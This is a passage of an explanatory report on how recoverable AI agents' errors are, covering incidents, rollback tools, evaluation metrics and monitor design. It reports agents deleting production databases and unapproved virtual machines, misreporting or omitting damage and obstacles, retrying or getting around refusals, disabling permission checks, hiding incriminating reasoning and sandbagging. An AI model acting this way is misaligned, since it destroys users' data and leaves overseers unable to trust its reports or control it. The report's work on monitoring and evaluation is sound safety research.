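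TV4 then investigated and said that the cause was human error and that no AI was involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that a backup had failed but the raw footage survived. Editors have to cut the season again, which moves the premiere to 2027.

The allegation should not count as an AI incident, because TV4's investigation contradicts it, although TV4 has an interest in how the story looks and Aftonbladet's sources may know something TV4 has not disclosed. The case is still a useful comparison, because the loss would have been the same whether a person or an AI did the deleting.

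| | PocketOS | Replit | Television season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible action | Missing | Present | Missing |
| Separate backup | Present, but only the host could use it | Present | Failed |
| Permission check | Missing | Missing | Unknown |
| Prompt and correct report | Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes | The agent wrongly reported that the data was beyond recovery | Unknown |
| An AI agent did it | Customer and host agree | Customer and developer agree | Alleged, and TV4 denies it |

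### What the tools for undoing can reverse

A checkpoint saves the state of a system at one moment. If a company takes a snapshot at 2 a.m. and an agent empties the database at 5 p.m., restoring the snapshot loses 15 hours of bookings. Point-in-time recovery prevents most of this loss by also archiving a log of every change, so engineers can rebuild the database as it stood at 4:59. On Railway, restoring an ordinary backup removes all the newer ones, so choosing the wrong backup can destroy the right one. Railway's documentation includes a warning about this, but an agent could easily miss it.

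Backups also expire. In a support thread titled *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer's data had disappeared before the oldest surviving backup was made, so every remaining backup contained an empty database. Railway's staff recovered the data another way.

Staged deletion hides data at once and erases it later, so it prevents loss only if somebody notices the mistake before the data is erased. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and a 48-hour delay has expired. A harness could similarly hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, but emails can't be reliably recalled once they are sent.

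A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent subtracts money from one account and crashes before adding it to another, the database cancels the subtraction. This protection covers only systems that take part in the transaction. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that long transactions also slow down other users or force further rollbacks. Transactions therefore suit a payment better than an hour's work across several companies' websites.

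The usual alternative for long jobs is a saga, a series of small transactions that each have a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and then a hotel but cannot get a car, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Even when a mistaken flight booking can be cancelled, the airline may keep a fee, and someone else may have missed the last seat in the meantime. Leaked data shows most clearly that a later action can't always repair an error. A company can change a leaked password to make it useless, but it can't make a stranger forget a medical record they have read.

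### Does compensation work for agents?

Programmers normally write the compensating steps in advance, which is difficult when an agent chooses its actions as it goes. RAC instead records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, the software first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a language model to find another tool that would do the job. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs a compensating action for each completed call, filling in details such as the booking number from the earlier results. Finally, it adds a summary to the agent's context showing which bookings no longer exist.

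Developers can specify which tool reverses which, for instance that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight". In most of the tests, a language model had to work out the pairs. Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task and its compensations beforehand. All used Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the results on three problems whose descriptions did not list everything that might go wrong:

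| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is the best test of undoing, because the agent must cancel two bookings that succeeded. But each method had only three runs, so the result is weak evidence. If RAC and the ordinary agent were equally good and succeeded in two of their six combined runs, both successes would be RAC's one time in five by chance. RAC carried out 15 compensating actions on this problem, although a run needed only two. When Perera and colleagues switched to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every method, including RAC, failed all three runs.

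The larger test simulated customer service. In telecom, RAC completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 2% for SagaLLM and 1% for the ordinary agent. SagaLLM still had a 100% success rate, because the benchmark also counts a run as successful if the agent hands over to a human and leaves no side effects. RAC completed more tasks but used more tokens, 176,000 per task compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

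Three of the four authors work at the software company WSO2. The team had to repair SagaLLM's published code before running it. Automatic compensation looks promising for bookings and orders, but there are too few results to show how reliable it is.

RAC probably would not have undone the deletion at PocketOS. It starts when a tool reports an error or a user-written check finds one, and the API reported no problem with the deletion. There was also no command to restore a deleted volume. *ALAS* (2025), a design for agents that plan around disruptions, requires a reversal for every operation that changes something, but a designer can specify one only if the service offers it. When RAC finds no compensating action, it assumes that the call had no side effects, so it could report a complete rollback after a run that sent a contract to the wrong client.

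### Errors that nobody reports

Delays and backups help people repair an error only if they learn of it in time. Suppose a company keeps deleted data for 48 hours, its agent immediately reports 80% of its mistaken deletions, and staff discover the others a week later. Then 20% of the mistaken deletions become permanent. If the agent reports only 60%, the permanent losses double, even though it makes no more mistakes.

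Newer models are not always better at reporting obstacles that blocked their work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out such obstacles, for example a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

Failing to mention a missing file is much less serious than concealing a deletion, and the tests did not measure lasting harm. But a user who believes the work is finished has no reason to look for damage. The improvement from instructions is encouraging, but instructions also failed at PocketOS and Replit. An automatic message from the storage service to the data's owner would be safer, because it does not depend on the agent detecting or reporting the damage.

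### What case reports can support

Nobody has published how often agents with similar access have worked on live systems without deleting anything. The PocketOS deletion could be one failure in ten thousand such runs or one in a hundred million. Estimating the rate of such rare losses requires other methods. A clean record is also weak evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

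The cases that become known are also unusual. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, but a developer who reverses an agent's mistaken deletion after a minute has little to write about. Published cases therefore probably make agents' errors look harder to repair than they are. Unnoticed leaks and wrong figures are missing too, which has the opposite effect.

Most of the details come from people with something at stake. Crane was a customer in a crisis who had already contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product. They disagreed about who was to blame, so their agreement on the sequence of events is good evidence for that sequence.

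Several reports of one incident can also rest on a single early account. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry written by software, lists all the backups as deleted. The AI Incident Database carries a press report that dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", although April 25 was a Saturday. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the data as lost without a rollback, although the rollback had worked. A count of irreversible losses based on these entries would include two databases that their owners recovered.

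## Designing an evaluation and a monitor for recoverability

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that a failure count must be divided by exposure, such as task-hours or tool calls, to give a rate. Incident reports lack exposure data, but an evaluation can record it from the start. To measure recoverability, the evaluation must also follow each error until the agent repairs it, the damage becomes permanent or the run ends.

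### Seven quantities to report together

| Quantity | How to calculate it | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Errors ÷ steps | Ignores repair |
| Recovery rate | Repaired errors ÷ all errors | Rises if the agent makes many trivial errors |
| Time to notice | Steps from the error to the first sign that the agent has noticed it | Has no value when an agent recovers without diagnosing the error |
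| Time to repair | Steps from the error to its repair | Leaves out errors that were still open when the run ended |
| Steps spent on repair | Steps on repair attempts, including failed ones ÷ all steps | Is zero for an agent that never tries |
| Success after an error | Completed runs with an error ÷ all runs with an error | Depends on how hard the tasks are |
| Losses that cannot be undone | Runs with such a loss ÷ all runs | Can be zero by luck |

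The last row has to include successful runs, since an agent can finish its task and still destroy something on the way.

Time to notice an error and time to repair it are separate measures because an agent that notices late needs better feedback from its tools, while one that notices quickly but repairs slowly needs a better way to fix errors. Duan and colleagues found that when agents on desktop tasks noticed an error and then repaired it, 73.3% of the repairs came within two steps of noticing. They could time only 600 of the 659 desktop repairs because the rest had no clear start or end. An evaluation should report how many repairs it leaves out for this reason.

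### What researchers and developers report now

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics and applies them to 15 models, but none of the metrics is a recovery rate. The closest is fault robustness, the ratio of an agent's accuracy when the software injects tool faults with a probability of 20% to its normal accuracy. Most models scored near the maximum of 1. But an agent could score 0.9 either by meeting many faults and recovering from most of them, or by meeting few and recovering from none.

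Rabanser and colleagues sensibly keep safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time. An evaluation of recoverability should report irreversible losses separately for the same reason.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 87 recorded whether the agent overstepped its limits or violated its specification, but only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome. Running out of budget was grouped with failure in 79.

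Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards. The tests of destructive actions in OpenAI's cards measure whether a model avoids damage, not whether it can repair damage. In the card for GPT-5.6, the Sol model scores 0.83 for not overwriting users' data, and 0.44 for both leaving the data intact and completing the task correctly.

A test in the GPT-6 Astra card comes closer to measuring recovery. Each run begins just after Auto-review, a second model that checks commands in OpenAI's coding agent, has refused an action. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or gets around the refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Counting safer alternatives separately from stops would show how often the model recovers from a refusal.

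Anthropic's published figures also concern unwanted behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, or starting subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a completion is a single model response and a run contains 200 of them, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that almost 2% of runs include such behaviour.

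### Runs that end before the repair

Suppose an agent makes ten errors. It repairs four after one step and two more after three steps. The other four are still unrepaired when their runs reach the step limit, which comes two steps after the error in three cases and five steps after it in the fourth. Counting those four as permanent gives a recovery rate of 60%, and leaving them out gives 100%.

Survival analysis avoids both mistakes by using each run for as long as it lasted. After one step, six of the ten errors are still open, a share of 0.6. Three of those runs then reach their budget, leaving three errors under observation. The agent repairs two of these at step three, so the share still open is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and the estimated chance of repair within three steps is 80%. This calculation is called the Kaplan–Meier method. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) and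 *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) use it to study how long agents wait before they take an early reward, and it would work equally well for repairs.

An error can also stay open because the agent gave up or destroyed something it needed. That is an outcome of the run, and treating it as a cut-off would overstate recovery. Let a be the chance of repair at each step and b the chance that repair becomes impossible or the agent gives up. If both stay constant, then

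chance of repair within K steps = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᴷ]

Bouke uses the same formula for the chance that an agent oversteps its limits. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.05, the agent repairs about half of its errors within two steps, 76% within five and 86% with no step limit. These figures are close to a direct estimate of recoverability because they depend on the budget left. Treating giving up as a cut-off would raise the five-step figure to 83%.

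These methods assume that runs stop for reasons unrelated to how well they are going. A fixed step budget usually meets this assumption, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail violates it, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) explains. Late errors leave the fewest steps for recovery and may also be harder to fix, so an evaluator should draw separate curves for early and late errors. If the agent knows its budget, a curve measured with a 50-step budget may not hold for a 100-step budget.

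The surest way to learn what happens after the cut-off is to let some runs continue past it. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes software that sets how far to extend each run while keeping the average extra cost within a limit. Because the software also sets the probability of each extension, evaluators can tell how likely each run was to be cut off.

A run cut off by its budget counts as a failure for a user who will run the agent with the same budget, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded with a larger one. Evaluators can account for both cases by recording cut-offs separately.

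### Comparing agents from the same errors

A careful agent may have a low recovery rate because it makes only hard errors. To compare agents at repair, an evaluator can give them all the same errors:

1. Run every agent on the same tasks, and save the environment and the history at each error.
2. Choose an equal number of saved errors from each agent.
3. Let every agent continue several times from every saved state, with the same number of steps left.
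4. Compare the agents on each state before averaging, and report each agent's results on its own errors separately.

Recovery rates on an agent's own errors and on shared errors need to be reported separately because robot policies did especially badly from states their own failures had produced, and language agents might too. The rate on an agent's own errors is still the right one for predicting its losses in use. The rate on shared errors shows which agent is better at repair.

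Testing both agents from the same states also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two agents each try the same 100 states once. Both recover from 50, and neither recovers from 30. Agent A alone recovers from 15 of the remaining 20, and agent B alone recovers from the other 5. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

Detecting a large difference in success rates takes far fewer runs than detecting a small one. In a simulation, the cautious rule of Xu and colleagues nearly always identified the better of two responses after 128 runs of each when their success rates differed by 40 percentage points. When the rates differed by 6 points, it almost never did, even after 512 runs of each. Xu and colleagues also found that shuffling which results belonged to which saved state changed 8–13% of their conclusions about individual cases,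 so the evaluator has to record the saved state with each result.

Developers already have much of the software for this. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each write a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' replies. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The same method could measure recovery if OpenAI chose conversations that already contained an error and let the models continue for longer.

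### How much 50 errors can show

Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 steps of ordinary work and repairs 45 of them. Its recovery rate is 90%. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%.

That range matters more than it might seem to. In the Markov chain with a 5% chance of error and a 2% chance of finishing at each working step, reliability is

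0.02 / (0.07 − 0.05 × recovery rate)

A recovery rate of 90% gives a reliability of 0.80. The ends of the interval give 0.65 and 0.90, so the agent might fail anywhere from one task in ten to more than one in three. With 180 repairs out of 200 errors, the range would narrow to about 0.73 to 0.86. Both ranges would be wider if they included uncertainty in the error rate, which in practice is also an estimate.

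The calculation also assumes that the 50 errors are independent, but errors in the same run often share a cause. If the errors come from 20 runs and repair outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.4, the 50 errors carry about as much information as 31 independent ones. The interval for the recovery rate then widens to about 75–96%, and the range for reliability to 0.61–0.92.

An evaluator can allow for the correlation without knowing its size. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws 20 whole runs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculates the sample's recovery rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these rates is the interval. Drawing single errors instead would ignore the correlation and make the interval too narrow. With very few runs, or if the agent repaired every error, even the interval from whole runs is too narrow.

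Measuring rare losses takes far more runs. If an agent does irreversible damage in 1% of runs, there is a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that 300 runs will all be clean. A clean record in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 100 losses a day for a company that runs the agent 10,000 times a day. Lowering the upper limit on the loss rate to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. In OpenAI's simulation, neither model received a flag at the highest severity in 54,218 tasks, which puts the upper limit at about one such flag in 18,000 tasks. That limit does not cover serious behaviour that the monitor would miss.

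### Switching the monitor off in some runs

Once a monitor intervenes, nobody can see what the agent would have done alone. To estimate the monitor's benefit, evaluators can run the agent in a sandbox, record every alarm, and ignore a random half of them. If 70 of 100 runs succeed when the monitor intervenes and 55 of 100 succeed when its alarms are ignored, the estimated benefit is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28. Copying each run at the alarm and continuing both with and without the intervention gives more information per run, because it separates the runs the monitor rescued from those it harmed. Neither test is suitable for a live system, where ignoring an alarm could result in losing a database.

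The log should record a stop by the monitor as a separate outcome. Otherwise, a strict monitor could make an agent look safer or less capable than it is. Bouke treats such a stop as an event that competes with completion and with the agent's own decision to stop.

### What the monitor sees and predicts

A monitor needs the user's request, the agent's actions and their results, and the number of steps left. It also needs facts the agent may not know, such as whether a backup exists. The agent's written reasoning is useful, but a monitor should not depend on it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive behaviour from the agent's actions alone, but that deliberate underperformance is hard to tell from honest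 failure.

Designers can train the monitor to predict any of three things:

| Prediction | Training data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the task will fail | Finished runs | High risk doesn't mean that help would work |
| Whether the agent will repair an error | Runs with labelled errors | Help may be useless even if the agent won't recover |
| The result of each available option | Paired runs from saved states | Expensive, and covers only the kinds of help tested |

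Predicting the result of each option is the best choice where designers can copy runs, since it led to the best decisions in the paired household tests. Where they can't copy runs, predicting repair is a reasonable start.

### How costs set the threshold

Suppose the monitor has found an error that anyone could still repair. Let p be the chance that the agent won't repair it alone, L the loss if it stays unrepaired, and c the cost of interrupting. Help fixes a share s of the errors that the agent would have left, and spoils a share d of the repairs that it would have made. Intervening saves psL on average and costs c + (1 − p)dL, so the monitor should step in when

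p > (c + dL) / ((s + d)L)

With c = 3, s = 0.6 and d = 0.05, the threshold is 54% for a loss of 10 and 12% for a loss of 100, so a single alarm level would be wrong for at least one of the two losses. The threshold never falls below d/(s + d), here 8%, however large the loss, because clumsy help can cause the same loss. The formula assumes that help works equally well in every state.

Many companies won't know these costs well enough. Xiao and colleagues set a limit on harm instead. On development data, they kept only the thresholds that spoiled no more than an allowed share of the runs with correct observations, then chose the threshold with the largest net gain in the other runs. Such a limit is easier to explain to a manager than a loss of 100 units, but a very low limit takes many runs to verify.

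### Checking irreversible actions first

The harness has to check an irreversible action before it runs, however confident the agent is, rather than wait to see whether the agent recovers. Once a mistaken irreversible deletion has run, p is 1 and s is 0, so no threshold helps. An agent that takes 1,000 irreversible actions a month, each with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 99.9%, will still make one mistake a month on average. Verifying the 99.9% would take about 3,000 labelled actions without a mistake.

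In a case from the GPT-5.6 card, a user of OpenAI's internal tools authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files by force. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. A check that compared the names in the command with the names the user had approved would have caught this without an estimate of confidence.

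Asking the user for confirmation also helps, but less for models that are already careful. In deliberately difficult office tasks, OpenAI gave its models a policy on when to ask for approval. Unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. A policy in the prompt is only an instruction, and an agent may retry after a refusal, as Sol sometimes did. The storage or payment system should therefore block any action that would cause serious losses until it receives approval.

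Too many checks would make an agent useless, so designers should reserve them for actions that the surrounding system can't reverse. Changing the system can change which actions those are. At Railway, a 48-hour delay let the customer reverse a deletion that looked irreversible.

### Refitting after every change

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system may no longer hold after its prompt, model, tools or workflow changes, and that engineers should retest the affected parts. Evidence about a recovery monitor is especially vulnerable to such changes because the monitor predicts what one particular agent will do next. The monitor built by Duan and colleagues takes the agent's model as an input and uses a different threshold for each model.

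An alarm threshold that suits one agent can be wrong for a better one. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failing runs and raises false alarms on 10% of the others. If the agent fails 20% of its tasks, two-thirds of the alarms are correct. If a new model fails only 5%, about 30% of the alarms are correct, and the rest interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

Saving a library of error states reduces the work of retesting, because engineers can run each new version from the same states before release. They also need to add errors from the new version, since it may no longer make the mistakes in the old collection.

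### Where step confidence still helps

Step confidence is still useful. For reversible actions, a calibrated score estimates the chance of an error, which the monitor can combine with the chance of repair and the size of the loss. The confidence an agent states at the end of a research task is also a good guide to whether to start again. During development, evaluators can use low scores to choose which states to copy, but they will miss confident errors unless they also copy some states at random.

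Agents can also forecast at every step whether the whole run will succeed. A monitor that compares this forecast with a cost-based threshold needs accurate probabilities, and AUROC can't test their accuracy because it measures only ranking. Raghu and colleagues recommend a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If a run has a 70% chance of success, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9.

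Raghu and colleagues score the forecast at every step and by default give early steps more weight, because early forecasts can still change what happens. In their tests, recalibrating the forecasts could change this score substantially while the rankings stayed almost the same. To decide whether an agent's forecast belongs in the monitor, designers can fit the monitor with and without it and use this score to compare the two versions on new runs.
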